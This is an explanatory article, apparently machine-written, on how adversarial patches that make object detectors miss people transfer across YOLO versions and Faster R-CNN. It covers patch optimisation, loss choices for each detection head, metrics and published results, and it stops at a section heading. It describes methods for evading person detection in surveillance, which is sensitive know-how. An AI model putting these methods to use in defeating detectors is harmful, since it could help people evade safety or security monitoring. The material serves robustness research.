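# Transfer of adversarial patches across object detector generations

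## Detectors, their versions, and adversarial patches

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, each with a class name such as "person" or "car" and a score between 0 and 1. Surveillance cameras, cars, drones and factory lines all use them. An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image with pixels optimised to make a detector fail wherever the region appears. Such a patch can make the detector miss the person behind it, whether the patch is printed and held in front of the body or pasted into a digital picture. Researchers call this a vanishing attack, or an evasion attack on detection.

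An adversarial patch is optimised against a detector, called the source detector. Any detector used to test the finished patch is a target detector, and the patch transfers to the extent that it still degrades that detector's performance. A test on the source detector itself is white-box, while a test on a detector whose internals the patch-maker never used is black-box.

Transfer matters to anyone replacing a detector, because a patch that defeats the installed version may or may not defeat the new one. The YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family has gone through more than a dozen numbered releases in ten years. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), whose company makes several of the versions, describe it as the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. In April 2019, less than a week after a paper showed how to hide people with a patch, a website was selling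 T-shirts with the pattern. The Google researcher David Ha tweeted that the print would be "useless against any system that doesn't deploy variants of YOLOv2", as Peng (2019) reported. Whether Ha was right depends a good deal on what counts as a variant.

### From pixels to boxes

A YOLO detector processes an image in a single pass. Its backbone, a deep stack of convolutional layers, turns the image into feature maps. These are grids of numbers, much coarser than the image, that encode the textures, edges and object parts at each location. Newer designs add a neck, which combines feature maps at different resolutions. The detection head then computes, for each grid cell, where an object's box might lie and what it might contain.

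YOLOv2, from 2016, shows the parts plainly, and it is the version that Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, attacked in the paper behind the T-shirts. Its output grid is 32 times coarser than the image, and each cell holds five predictions. Each of the five starts from an anchor, a template box with its own proportions, which the head shifts and stretches to fit. A prediction is a vector of the form

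[x, y, w, h, objectness, class 1, class 2, …, class n].

The first four numbers place the box. Objectness is the estimated probability that the box contains any object, and the class scores split the probability among the known classes, assuming there is an object. Multiplying objectness by a class score gives the detector's confidence that the box contains, for example, a person. An image of 416 by 416 pixels yields a grid of 13 by 13 cells with five candidate boxes each, or 845 in total, most of them on empty background.

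Two filters reduce the detector's candidate boxes to a usable list. The confidence threshold deletes every box that scores below a set value. Non-maximum suppression then removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats with what remains. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The online demonstration by Ultralytics, the company of Jocher and colleagues, defaults to a confidence threshold of 0.25 and an IoU threshold of 0.50.

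In a vanishing attack, the patch must lower the score of every candidate box on a person below the detection threshold, though not necessarily to zero. Lowering only the best box's score is not enough, because neighbouring cells usually produce their own boxes, and non-maximum suppression no longer deletes the second-best box once the best one drops out.

Not all detectors follow this plan. Faster R-CNN, from 2015, works in two stages. The first proposes regions that may contain something, and the second classifies each region and refines its box. Running both stages takes longer, so one-stage designs such as YOLO took over in real-time use. DETR, from 2020, replaced the grid of candidates with a fixed set of "object queries", learned vectors that a transformer refines step by step until each one stands for an object or for nothing. A transformer is a network built on attention, an operation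 that lets every part of the image influence the processing of every other part. In training, DETR pairs each real object with exactly one query, so it needs neither anchors nor non-maximum suppression. RT-DETR, from Baidu, is a version fast enough for video that puts a convolutional backbone in front of its transformer layers. A "transformer detector" may therefore share much of its early processing with convolutional detectors.

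### The YOLO releases

The table lists the releases that matter for patch research and the design change in each that is most relevant to an attack. Below, "generation" means one such numbered release.

| Release | Year | Makers | Change that bears on an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 2016 | Redmon, Farhadi | Anchors; objectness separate from class scores |
| YOLOv3 | 2018 | Redmon, Farhadi | Predictions at three scales; objectness kept |
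| YOLOv4 | 2020 | Bochkovskiy, Wang, Liao | New backbone and training recipe; objectness kept |
| YOLOv5 | 2020 | Ultralytics | Objectness kept in the original weights |
| YOLOX | 2021 | Ge and colleagues | No anchors; objectness kept |
| YOLOv6 | 2022 | Meituan | No anchors; restructured backbone |
| YOLOv7 | 2022 | Wang, Bochkovskiy, Liao | New backbone blocks; objectness kept |
| YOLOv8 | 2023 | Ultralytics | No anchors, no objectness |
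| YOLO-NAS | 2023 | Deci | Layout found by automated search; class scores only |
| YOLOv9 | 2024 | Wang, Yeh, Liao | New training signal; class scores only |
| YOLOv10 | 2024 | Tsinghua University | Two heads; no suppression step |
| YOLO11 | 2024 | Ultralytics | Revised blocks on the YOLOv8 pattern |
| YOLO12 | 2025 | Tian, Ye, Doermann | Design built around attention |
| YOLOv13 | 2025 | Lei and colleagues | Module that links distant image regions; suppression kept |
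| YOLO26 | 2026 | Ultralytics | Two heads; no suppression by default |

Several different groups developed the numbered YOLO versions. Joseph Redmon stopped after YOLOv3, and the development line then "divided into many branches", according to *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026). Chien-Yao Wang and Hong-Yuan Mark Liao worked on versions 4, 7 and 9, Ultralytics made 5, 8, 11 and 26, and Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, built YOLOv6. The branches also borrow from one another. Ultralytics notes on its models page that YOLOv9 runs on the YOLOv5 codebase, and Jocher and colleagues built YOLO26 on YOLO11 but took its two-headed design from YOLOv10. Moving from YOLOv7 to YOLOv8 therefore changes the developer as well as the version, while YOLOv8 and YOLO11 both come from Ultralytics. A patch that transfers from YOLOv7 to YOLOv8 has passed a different test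 from one that transfers from YOLOv8 to YOLO11, although both steps look like "one version up" in a table of results.

For attacks, the clearest break in the series is the removal of the objectness score, which YOLOv7 still computes. In YOLOv8, each location produces only a box and a set of class scores, and the highest class score alone serves as the detection confidence, which earlier versions computed partly from objectness. YOLO26's dense output has the same structure. Jocher and colleagues give its shape as 8,400 locations, each with four box values and one score per class. With 80 classes, that is 84 values per location, one fewer than YOLOv2's 85 per anchor because there is no objectness score.

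YOLOv10 removed the need for non-maximum suppression by training two heads on the same features. The one-to-many head learns to give several good boxes for each object, as older versions do, which supplies plenty of training signal. The one-to-one head learns to give a single box per object, so its output has no duplicates to suppress, and only this head runs in normal use. *YOLO26* (2025), an early review of the newest release, wrongly credits YOLO26 with being the first in the family to work without suppression. Jocher and colleagues, who made YOLO26, credit YOLOv10.

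YOLO26 keeps both heads after training. The one-to-one head returns at most 300 detections per image by default. The one-to-many head, with suppression switched back on, is usually slightly more accurate. Some chips and software runtimes cannot perform the sorting step that the one-to-one output needs, so the export tool automatically uses the one-to-many head for them. The same weights can therefore run as somewhat different detectors on two devices, and the result of a patch test on one may not hold on the other.

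YOLO12 is built around attention, whereas YOLOv10 and YOLO11 relied mainly on convolutions and had only some attention layers. A convolution combines only neighbouring cells, so a patch's influence spreads outward layer by layer, but attention can connect a patch on a person's chest with the far side of the image in one step. It is unclear from the design alone whether this would help or hinder an attack.

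YOLO26 is the newest of these releases. Ultralytics released it in January 2026, though some papers date it to 2025 because Ultralytics announced it at a company event that year. As of November 2026, a successor, YOLO27, had a preview page and a waiting list but no weights or launch date.

### How researchers optimise a patch

Patch optimisation changes the pixels of the patch until the network's output is wrong, while keeping the network's weights frozen. Ordinary training instead adjusts the weights, using fixed images, until the output is right.

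Thys and colleagues set out the procedure that most later work follows. They ran the detector on a collection of photographs to find the people. They randomly altered the current patch, which began as random noise, with small rotations, changes of size, brightness and contrast, and added noise, so that it would not depend on one exact view. They pasted the altered patch onto each person at a fixed place relative to the bounding box and ran the detector again. They used its scores to compute a loss, a number that is high when the detector still finds people. They then traced back through the frozen network how each patch pixel contributed to the loss, adjusted the pixels slightly to lower it, and repeated the cycle. Because the same patch had to work on many people in many photographs, the result was a general pattern that was not tied to one image.

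In general form the loss is a weighted sum:

L = L(score) + α · L(smooth) + β · L(colour).

The score term measures how strongly the detector still responds to the objects under the patch. The smoothness term adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which penalises fine speckle that a camera would blur away. The colour term constrains the pixel values. Thys and colleagues penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce, whereas Bayer, Münch and colleagues required only valid pixel values in *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection* (2024). The weights α and β set how much attack strength the maker gives up for a smoother or more printable patch.

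Only the score term refers to the detector's output, and the choice of score mattered a great deal. On YOLOv2, Thys and colleagues tried minimising objectness, the "person" class score, or the product of the two. They also tested a patch of random noise as a control, to measure how much detection drops merely from covering part of a person. The figures are for recall, the share of people detected, at a fixed threshold.

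| Patch on the person | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Optimised to lower the class score | 77.58% |
| Optimised to lower objectness × class score | 39.31% |
| Optimised to lower objectness | 26.46% |

The clean photographs score 100% by construction, because Thys and colleagues took the detector's own output on them as the truth. The table therefore counts how many of YOLOv2's original detections survive, and excludes people it missed from the start. Covering people with noise lowered the score by about 13 points. The objectness patch lowered it by about 60 points more than noise did, and this additional drop is the part attributable to optimisation.

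The class-score patch did barely ten points better than noise. The pictures suggest this is because YOLOv2's class scores compete for a fixed total, so lowering the "person" score raises another. When Thys and colleagues included the class score in the loss, one patch came out looking like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. They expected such a patch to transfer badly to detectors trained without a teddy-bear class, but reported no test of this. They also wrote that their patches "do not transfer well" to completely different architectures such as Faster R-CNN, but gave no figures.

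### Why the score term follows the head

The most successful of these attacks cannot be repeated unchanged on YOLOv8, because YOLOv8 has no objectness score to minimise. The loss must instead use a value that the new detection head does compute and that falls as the detection disappears.

Bayer and colleagues had to choose a loss term for each of 28 detectors, and their choice depended on the architecture. They minimised the highest objectness score over all boxes for YOLOv7, and the highest class score for YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR. For YOLOv10 they added the highest scores from the one-to-many and one-to-one heads, so that the patch had to suppress both. In the single-headed YOLO versions they took the scores before the last squashing function and before non-maximum suppression, where a small change in a pixel still produces a usable change in the score.

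The class-score patch performed poorly on YOLOv2, but this weakness does not apply to the newer heads. YOLOv8 scores each class independently, so the "person" score can fall without the "teddy bear" score rising. It also has no objectness score, so a low class score is enough to remove the box.

A finished patch can still harm a detector with another kind of head. The loss is used only to make the patch, and the resulting image can disturb the features that any head uses. Whether head changes weaken transfer in practice has to be tested, but they do complicate comparisons between source detectors. If patches made on YOLOv10 transfer better than patches made on YOLOv7, the cause may be the network, or it may be that the YOLOv10 loss targeted two heads and the YOLOv7 loss only one.

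### The two datasets

Two image datasets appear throughout this research. COCO (Common Objects in Context), which Microsoft and university researchers published in 2014, contains everyday photographs labelled with 80 classes of object, including people, cars and teddy bears. It is the standard training set for detectors, and most YOLO makers publish official weights trained on it. The INRIA Person dataset, from the French computer science institute of that name, is older and far smaller. It contains photographs of pedestrians, mostly upright and visible from head to foot.

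Thys and colleagues attacked a detector trained on COCO but optimised and tested their patch on INRIA images. They explained that people appear in too many different ways in COCO. Even a lone hand counts as a person, which leaves no consistent place for a patch. INRIA contains full-length pedestrians, which also resemble surveillance footage. Bayer and colleagues used the two datasets in the same way and added a second test on COCO images of people.

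An experiment on patches therefore uses three sets of data: the images that trained the detector, the images used to optimise the patch, and the images for the final test. Authors who write that a patch "transfers across datasets" may have changed only the test images. This shows that the patch works in other scenes, but not whether it works against a detector trained on different images.

### Five meanings of "another version"

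A detector can differ in at least five ways from the one used to make a patch, and reports of transfer do not always make clear which of these differences were tested.

A replacement detector can belong to a new generation, as when an operator goes from YOLOv8 to YOLO26. This is the change people usually have in mind, and it alters several things at once. YOLO26 arranges its heads differently from YOLO11 and computes box edges more simply. Jocher and colleagues also trained it with a new optimiser, new loss weighting and a new rule for matching small objects to grid cells. Any of these changes may be responsible when a patch loses its effect between two generations.

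A patch can be transferred to another size variant of the detector it was trained on. YOLO26 comes in five sizes, from n ("nano") to x ("extra large"), to suit more or less powerful hardware. Size variants have usually shared one design, with more or wider layers in the larger ones, but this is only a convention and may change. According to Roboflow's *What Is YOLO27?*, a preview by a company with a competing detector, the two small YOLO27 models are convolutional, while the two large ones use a transformer decoder with object queries. If the release follows this plan, the architecture will change more between YOLO27-s and YOLO27-m than it did between several past generations.

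Two versions of a detector can also share an architecture and training data and differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. Runs with different seeds end with different weights but similar accuracy, so a copy retrained with a new seed provides a baseline for the other comparisons. If a patch fails on that copy, it is tied to one particular set of weights, and its failure on the next generation is weak evidence about the new design. Comparisons that rely on official weights, such as Bayer and colleagues', cannot separate the effect of a new architecture from the effect of a new training run, because the two always change together.

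Operators in industry seldom run a detector exactly as published. They take the COCO weights and continue training on new data, such as their own images of pallets or helmets. The resulting network has the same name and layers as the original, and its weights are derived from public ones that a patch-maker can download. A detector trained from scratch on private images doesn't start from public weights, so it makes sense to test the two cases separately even though both count as "other data".

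Finally, someone may harden the weights by retraining the detector on images that contain adversarial patches, with the people in them correctly labelled. Of the five changes, only this one directly targets the detector's vulnerability to patches. It need not alter the architecture or the version number, so an operator could stay on YOLOv8 and have a detector that resists known patches better than a YOLO26 that hasn't been hardened.

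Version names do not reliably show which of these changes has happened. Ultralytics states that current releases of its software load updated "YOLOv5u" weights when a user asks for YOLOv5. YOLOv5u combines the YOLOv5 backbone with the YOLOv8 head, which has no anchors and no objectness. Papers from 2021 and 2026 can therefore both report an attack on "YOLOv5" even though the detectors attacked have different heads and weights.

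## How transfer is measured

Researchers have not agreed on how to compute the harm a patch does, so two papers can report different amounts of transfer for the same patch and pair of detectors. Most researchers start from average precision (AP). For the class "person", an evaluator sorts every box the detector returned on the test images by confidence and works down the list. A box is correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a labelled person meets a set threshold, often 0.5, and no earlier box has matched that person. Otherwise it is a false positive. At each step the evaluator records precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of labelled people found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

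mAP is the mean of AP over all classes, but usage varies. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "mAP" only for an average over several IoU thresholds. Averaging over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 gives lower figures than using 0.5 alone, because higher thresholds require tighter boxes. Readers therefore need to check which average each paper used before comparing the drops they report.

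### From clean AP to the transfer ratio

*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reports baseline APs of 0.59 with no patches and 0.52 with plain grey patches for YOLOv10 detecting people in COCO photographs. In an invented example, a patch made on another detector lowers the AP to 0.42, and a white-box patch, optimised on YOLOv10 itself, lowers it to 0.32. C denotes the clean AP, G the grey-patch AP, P the AP under the transferred patch and W the AP under the white-box patch.

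| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | C − P | 0.17 |
| Proportional drop | (C − P) / C | 29% |
| Harm beyond occlusion | G − P | 0.10 |
| Transfer ratio, no occlusion control | (C − P) / (C − W) | 0.17 / 0.27 = 0.63 |
| Transfer ratio, with occlusion control | (G − P) / (G − W) | 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50 |

The absolute drop is the most common of these measures and the easiest to misread. In their 2024 comparison of 28 detectors, Bayer and colleagues call their measure a "relative" drop but describe the difference between two mAP values. Someone who read the example's drop of 0.17 as a proportional loss would conclude that YOLOv10 still had an AP of 0.49, when it has 0.42.

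*Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models* (Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues, 2025) uses the proportional formula, which divides the fall in a detector's score by its starting score, for an attack that alters pixels across the whole image. This puts strong and weak detectors on one scale but magnifies losses on the weak ones. A fall of 0.17 is 29% for a detector that starts at 0.59 and 57% for one that starts at 0.30. The result can also be negative, because a few of the detectors did slightly better on the altered images.

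Both kinds of drop include occlusion, the harm done by covering people up, which accounts for 0.07 of the 0.17 in the example. Bayer and colleagues used the remainder, here 0.10, as the measure in their 2026 experiments. Subtracting occlusion matters even more for the transfer ratio, because occlusion adds the same amount to the numerator and denominator and so pulls the ratio towards 1. Without this correction, a plain grey patch with no optimised pixels would get a transfer ratio of 0.07 / 0.27, or 0.26, and would appear to be about a quarter as strong as a white-box attack.

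Measuring from the clean AP also inflates transfer in published figures. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) tested patches from several YOLO and Faster R-CNN detectors on one another, and reported APs for clean images and grey patches as well. A patch from one Faster R-CNN model, R50-C4, lowered YOLOv3's AP from 81.6% to 57.6%, while YOLOv3's own patch lowered it to 17.8%. The transfer ratio is therefore 0.38 when measured from the clean AP. A grey patch alone lowered the AP to 65.6%, and the ratio measured from that baseline is 0.17.

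Instead of correcting the formula, a study can change the ground truth. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023), a benchmark for aerial and satellite images, scores each detector against its own detections on the clean images, which fixes clean AP at 100%. Thys and colleagues measured recall on the same principle. But this gives each target a different list of objects. A weak detector's list probably contains mostly large, unobstructed people, while a strong detector's list also includes the distant figures that are easiest to lose. The list also includes the detector's mistakes. If it labels a coat rack as a person in the clean image, a patch that corrects the error counts as harmful.

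### Success rates and thresholds

An operator may care more about whether a detector triggers an alarm than about the area under a curve. Success rates measure this more directly, but they require a fixed confidence threshold. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) defines a disappearance rate as the share of labelled objects that no box with confidence above 0.5 sufficiently overlaps. This includes objects the detector already missed before the attack, so the rate needs to be reported with a clean baseline.

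Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, build the occlusion control into the formula:

ASR = (1/N) · Σ max(0, 1 − n(adversarial) / n(white)).

ASR stands for attack success rate, N is the number of images, and n is the number of detections in one image, first with the adversarial patch and then with a plain white patch in the same place. A value of 1 means that the detector finds nothing. The formula has a small upward bias because an image in which the adversarial patch happens to produce extra detections counts as 0 instead of a negative number. Chance fluctuations can therefore only raise the average, so even a useless patch would score a little above zero.

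The measured success rate also depends on whether a study counts people or images. Nguyen and colleagues describe a "fooling ratio" that counts an image as a success only if every box in it disappears. A patch that hides three of the four people in every photograph would have a success rate of 75% per person and 0% per image.

Whether a patch counts as successful also depends on the confidence threshold. If a patch lowers a person's score from 0.90 to 0.40, the detector misses the person at a threshold of 0.5 but still detects them at 0.25, the default in the Ultralytics demonstration. AP depends only on the order of the boxes by score. If every score in the test set fell by half, AP would hardly change, yet the detector would miss many more people at a fixed threshold. Wu and colleagues reported both measures for this reason, noting that someone has to pick the threshold by hand.

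Choosing a confidence threshold is harder when comparing detector generations. YOLOv8 has no objectness score, so a threshold of 0.5 may not be as strict there as in YOLOv7. A fairer test would set each detector's threshold to give the same number of false alarms on clean images, then count how many people the patch hides from each detector.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) compares video of the same cars with and without printed patches. It divides the average objectness score with patches by the average without them, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. The ratio works on a single detector, but it cannot be computed for generations that have no objectness score. The paper's other measure, based on the share of frames in which the detector finds the car, can be used for any generation.

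AP can also fall sharply while the detector still finds the people. Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors*, placed patches in a corner of the image, away from any person. One patch, made with a method by Lee and Kolter, cut YOLOv2's AP for people from 76.13% to 10.56%. When they discarded the boxes that YOLOv2 had drawn on the patch itself, AP returned to 74.36%. Most of the drop had come from high-confidence false positives on the patch, which lowered precision. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) had introduced this filter in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*. It barely changed the AP for their own patch, from 59.36% to 59.47%, because that patch was a vanishing attack, which suppresses detections of real objects. A transfer table that reports only unfiltered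 AP therefore doesn't show whether a patch suppressed real detections or added false ones.

### How the set-up moves the result

Patch size has the clearest effect. On images of 416 by 416 pixels, Pavlitskaya and colleagues found that patches smaller than 60 by 60 pixels never reached a success rate of 50%, whereas a patch of 100 by 100, which covers 5.78% of the image, exceeded 90%. The exact figures are imprecise because the comparison used only eight test images, but success rose steeply with patch size.

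Even one research group's results are hard to compare across papers, because the rules for sizing and placing patches change. In 2024 Bayer and colleagues scaled each patch to 75% of the shorter side of the person's box. In 2026 they used 50% for the main results, which gives less than half the area. They also put patches on only about half of the people, chosen at random, and sometimes pasted an extra copy elsewhere in the image. Even if a patch hid everyone wearing it, the detector could still find the other half, so AP could not fall close to zero. A drop of 0.17 under the 2026 rules may therefore reflect a stronger patch than a drop of 0.25 under the 2024 rules.

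Patch scale during optimisation also matters. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) deliberately reduced it in *T-SEA* because a suitable scale favours broad patterns over fine local ones, and broad patterns lose less when the patch shrinks to fit a distant person.

An attack's success can depend heavily on where the patch is placed. Pavlitskaya and colleagues optimised one patch at the exact centre of the image, where it reached a success rate of 95%. When they moved it by a single pixel, the rate fell to about 18%. Patches optimised at random positions reached 72.1% when tested at varying positions. If a transfer test shifts the patch even slightly while changing the detector, the result may therefore reflect the shift rather than the change of detector. Bayer and colleagues avoided this in 2026 by fixing the random seed that controls placement, so that their test images differed only in the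 content of the patches.

Input resolution is easy to overlook because the software changes it without notice. A patch that is 50 pixels wide after one detector shrinks the frame to 416 pixels is 77 pixels wide if the next detector works at 640. Nguyen and colleagues list transfer across resolutions separately from transfer across architectures, but an operator who installs a new detector with a larger input changes both at once. Resolution also matters when the patch is optimised. Wu and colleagues optimised their Faster R-CNN patches on images with a shorter side of 250 pixels and tested them at 800, because they found that the lower resolution produced more effective attacks. For YOLO they used 640 by 640 throughout. Some of the difference between their YOLO and Faster R-CNN patches may come from these choices of resolution.

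The size of the occlusion effect depends on the evaluation images. Bayer and colleagues (2024) found that patches of uniform noise did negligible harm on INRIA's pedestrian images but much more on COCO's more complex scenes. An uncorrected drop on COCO therefore reflects more plain occlusion than an equal drop on INRIA. The choice of images also changes the clean baseline. When Labarbarie and colleagues moved their patch to the opposite corner, they had to select other photographs in which it touched no person, and clean AP rose from 76.13% to 80.01%. Manasut and colleagues tested each detector on validation images from the dataset it was trained on. This is sensible for measuring what an owner would lose, but the images then change along with the target detector.

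The choice of control patch can also affect the measured transfer. Pavlitskaya and colleagues saw no significant difference when they replaced white with other plain colours, but Wu and colleagues' detectors responded differently to different controls. YOLOv3, for example, kept an AP of 70.0% under random noise and 65.6% under grey. With noise as the control, the transfer ratio of the R50-C4 patch on YOLOv3 rises from 0.17 to 0.24. In 2024, Bayer and colleagues noticed that all their detectors were sensitive to one particular mid-grey, and suspected that the cause was training software that fills gaps between images with that shade. In 2026 they averaged over eleven grey levels, which makes the control less dependent on any single shade. Wu and colleagues also tried a crop from a Seurat painting that looked much like their best patch. It did not consistently beat plain grey, which suggests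 that a busy, crowd-like texture is not enough by itself to make a patch effective.

### What a transfer matrix needs

The usual way to present many tests is a matrix, with source detectors along one side, target detectors along the other, and a score in each cell. If the score is the AP that remains under attack, the lowest cells often belong to detectors that were poor to begin with. Wu and colleagues' R50-C4 patch lowered AP by almost the same amount on YOLOv2 (from 63.6% to 37.9%, a drop of 25.7 points) and YOLOv3 (from 81.6% to 57.6%, a drop of 24.0 points), but the remaining AP alone makes the attack on YOLOv2 look much more effective.

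*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports its results as remaining mAP, with white-box figures of 6.95% for YOLOv9 on INRIA and 0.40% for YOLOv3-tiny on COCO. These two figures can't be used to rank the patches because the detectors and datasets differ.

A patch's average score also depends on which target detectors are included. Huang and colleagues summarise each patch by its mean AP over seven black-box detectors. For a YOLOv2 patch made with the older method of Thys and colleagues, the mean was 36.46%, but it rises to 42.5% for the same patch if the two "tiny" networks are excluded. One correction, which Nguyen and colleagues borrow from research on image classification, is to fit a curve across many detectors that predicts performance under attack from clean performance. Detectors above the curve resist attack better than their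 clean accuracy alone would suggest.

A matrix also needs its diagonal entries, where source and target are the same detector. The source's entry shows whether the optimisation worked, since a patch's failure on other detectors tells us little if it also fails on its own. The target's entry shows how far a patch made for that target can reduce its detection performance. Without the diagonal, a small drop could mean that the patch does not transfer or that the target resists patches from any source, and an operator would draw different conclusions from the two.

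A transferred patch can, however, outperform the white-box patch on the diagonal. Wu and colleagues' YOLOv2 patch left R50-C4 at 21.1%, while the patch optimised on R50-C4 itself left it at 24.5%. With the grey control, the transfer ratio is 1.16. Optimisation finds a good patch but not necessarily the best one, so a ratio above 1 may reflect a poor white-box attack as much as excellent transfer.

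A transfer ratio should be reported alongside the harm in AP points, because it means little when its denominator is tiny. In Labarbarie and colleagues' figures, with false positives filtered out, the decoy patch does 1.77 points of white-box harm and 0.71 points of harm to a YOLO network with other weights, a transfer ratio of 0.40. For the vanishing patch of Saha and colleagues, the same calculation gives 0.58 / 16.66, or 0.03. The decoy's ratio is over ten times higher, although both patches lowered the new network's AP by less than one point.

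Each source detector needs several patches because optimisation starts from random pixels. Pavlitskaya and colleagues ran the same procedure ten times with different seeds and found that success rates on the source detector varied by up to 3.75%, even after averaging each run over its last five rounds. The spread on other detectors could well be larger. Bayer and colleagues used ten patches per source in 2024 and averaged over four per cell in 2026, when a single patch took about three and a half hours on a high-end graphics card. At that rate, the 280 patches in the earlier study would take about 41 days on one such card, which helps explain why many papers report only one patch per source.

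Testing more source-target pairs does not make up for having few patches or few trained detectors. Manasut and colleagues tested 1,764 pairs for significance as if the results were independent, but all the pairs came from 42 trained networks. Each network appears in dozens of pairs, so an oddity in one training run affects all of them. The p-values therefore probably overstate the strength of the evidence. Retrained copies of the networks would show how large such oddities are, and Wu and colleagues included some retrained copies among their targets.

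### Shared benchmarks

Several groups have tried to replace these separate test setups with shared ones. Labarbarie and colleagues propose testing every patch against three kinds of change: to the whole image, such as weather or compression; to the patch's size, angle or position; and to the detector, from new weights to a new architecture. Their own trial covered only new weights and a new position.

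*PADetBench* (2024) is much larger, with 23 attacks, 48 detectors and over 8,000 evaluations. It uses a driving simulator, which can repeat the weather, distance and viewing angle exactly with and without a patch, as photographs of a real street cannot. Clean objects and objects covered in random noise serve as controls. The results can't establish whether a ranking obtained on rendered scenes would hold for camera images.

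*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides a comparable resource for testing defences, with 13 patch attacks and 11 detectors. *REAP* (Hingun and colleagues, 2023) makes tests more realistic by simulating patches on road signs in varied positions and lighting. Existing attacks failed on most of its images, although the same kind of attack had achieved success rates close to 100% on simpler benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues class these as white-box tests, so a change of detector does not explain the gap. A patch that scores poorly on a new detector generation under realistic conditions might also have scored poorly on the old one, so measuring transfer requires testing both under the same conditions.

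## Transfer tests in attack papers, 2018 to 2023

Much of the early evidence on transfer comes from papers whose main purpose was to introduce new ways of making patches. Researchers tested each method on one or two detectors, then tried the finished patches on a few others. Six such papers, published between 2018 and 2023, cover transfer between YOLO and Faster R-CNN, as well as most of the steps from YOLOv2 to YOLOv5.

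### YOLO and Faster R-CNN

*DPATCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), the earliest of the six papers, reported almost complete transfer. The attack placed a small square, 40 by 40 pixels by default, in the top-left corner of each image, away from most of the objects. The square was optimised so that the detector would treat it as the only object in the scene. Both detectors in the study were trained on Pascal VOC 2007, a 20-class dataset older than COCO.

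| Patch | mAP of Faster R-CNN | mAP of YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.10% | 65.70% |
| Optimised on the same detector | 0.98% | 1.85% |
| Optimised on the other detector | 1.72% | 0.02% |

The patch made on Faster R-CNN harmed YOLO slightly more than YOLO's own patch did, although the two detectors work quite differently. The tests had no occlusion control, but a small patch in a corner covers little of the image. False positives on the patch itself, which Labarbarie and colleagues later measured, are a more serious concern, but they probably don't explain the whole result. A false box labelled "tv" lowers AP only for televisions, yet AP fell below 5% for all 20 classes in both transfer tests.

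Liu and colleagues designed most of their patches to make the detector assign a chosen label to the patch, and the results depended heavily on that label. On Faster R-CNN, a white-box patch labelled "cow" reduced mAP to 0.38%, while one labelled "boat" reduced it only to 33.50%. A poor choice of label could therefore weaken the attack far more than a change of detector did, and the paper reports only one transferred patch in each direction. Some of its averages are also wrong. For a patch with no assigned label on YOLO, the 20 class scores average 3.4%, but the printed mean is 0.00%.

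Patches made with COCO images transferred less well. They left the two VOC-trained detectors at 28.00% (Faster R-CNN) and 24.34% (YOLO), compared with 2.90% and a printed 0.00% for patches made with VOC images. It would be odd if changing the images weakened a patch more than changing the architecture did. Liu and colleagues do not make clear whether the source detector was also trained on COCO, so the test may have changed both the images and the source detector's training data.

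The results also cannot be placed in the sequence of YOLO versions, because the paper cites YOLOv2 but describes the 7 by 7 grid of the first YOLO. The experimenters enlarged that grid to 10 by 10.

Wu and colleagues put patches on people and added the controls that Liu and colleagues lacked. Their matrix includes two forms of Faster R-CNN. R50-C4 detects objects from a single layer of features, while R50-FPN, a slightly later design, combines features at several scales. The figures below are the AP for people.

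| Patch | R50-C4 | R50-FPN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 82.2% |
| Plain grey | 45.9% | 50.0% |
| Photograph of a dog | 50.9% | 48.2% |
| Made to fool an image classifier (Brown and colleagues) | 51.9% | 54.0% |
| Optimised on R50-C4 | 24.5% | 31.4% |
| Optimised on R50-FPN | 20.9% | 23.5% |

With the grey patch as the baseline, the transfer ratio is 0.70 from R50-C4 to R50-FPN and 1.17 in the other direction. The patch made for R50-FPN, the later design, therefore lowered R50-C4's score more than R50-C4's own patch did. The grey patch alone lowered R50-C4's score by 32.8 points, well over half of the 54.2-point drop caused by the adversarial patch made for it. On YOLOv3, the grey patch accounted for only a quarter of the white-box drop. A paper without a grey-patch control would therefore overstate transfer much more on this Faster R-CNN than on YOLOv3.

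The classifier patch harmed detection less than a plain grey patch did. Liu and colleagues had also shown example images in which a patch of this kind did not disrupt Faster R-CNN. On this evidence, a patch that fools an image classifier does not also fool an object detector.

Transfer between the two families was uneven. The patch made for YOLOv2 worked better on R50-C4 than R50-C4's own patch, but the patch made for R50-C4 was far less effective on YOLOv3 than YOLOv3's own patch. This was the only one of the six papers to include retrained copies among its targets.

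### From older versions to newer ones

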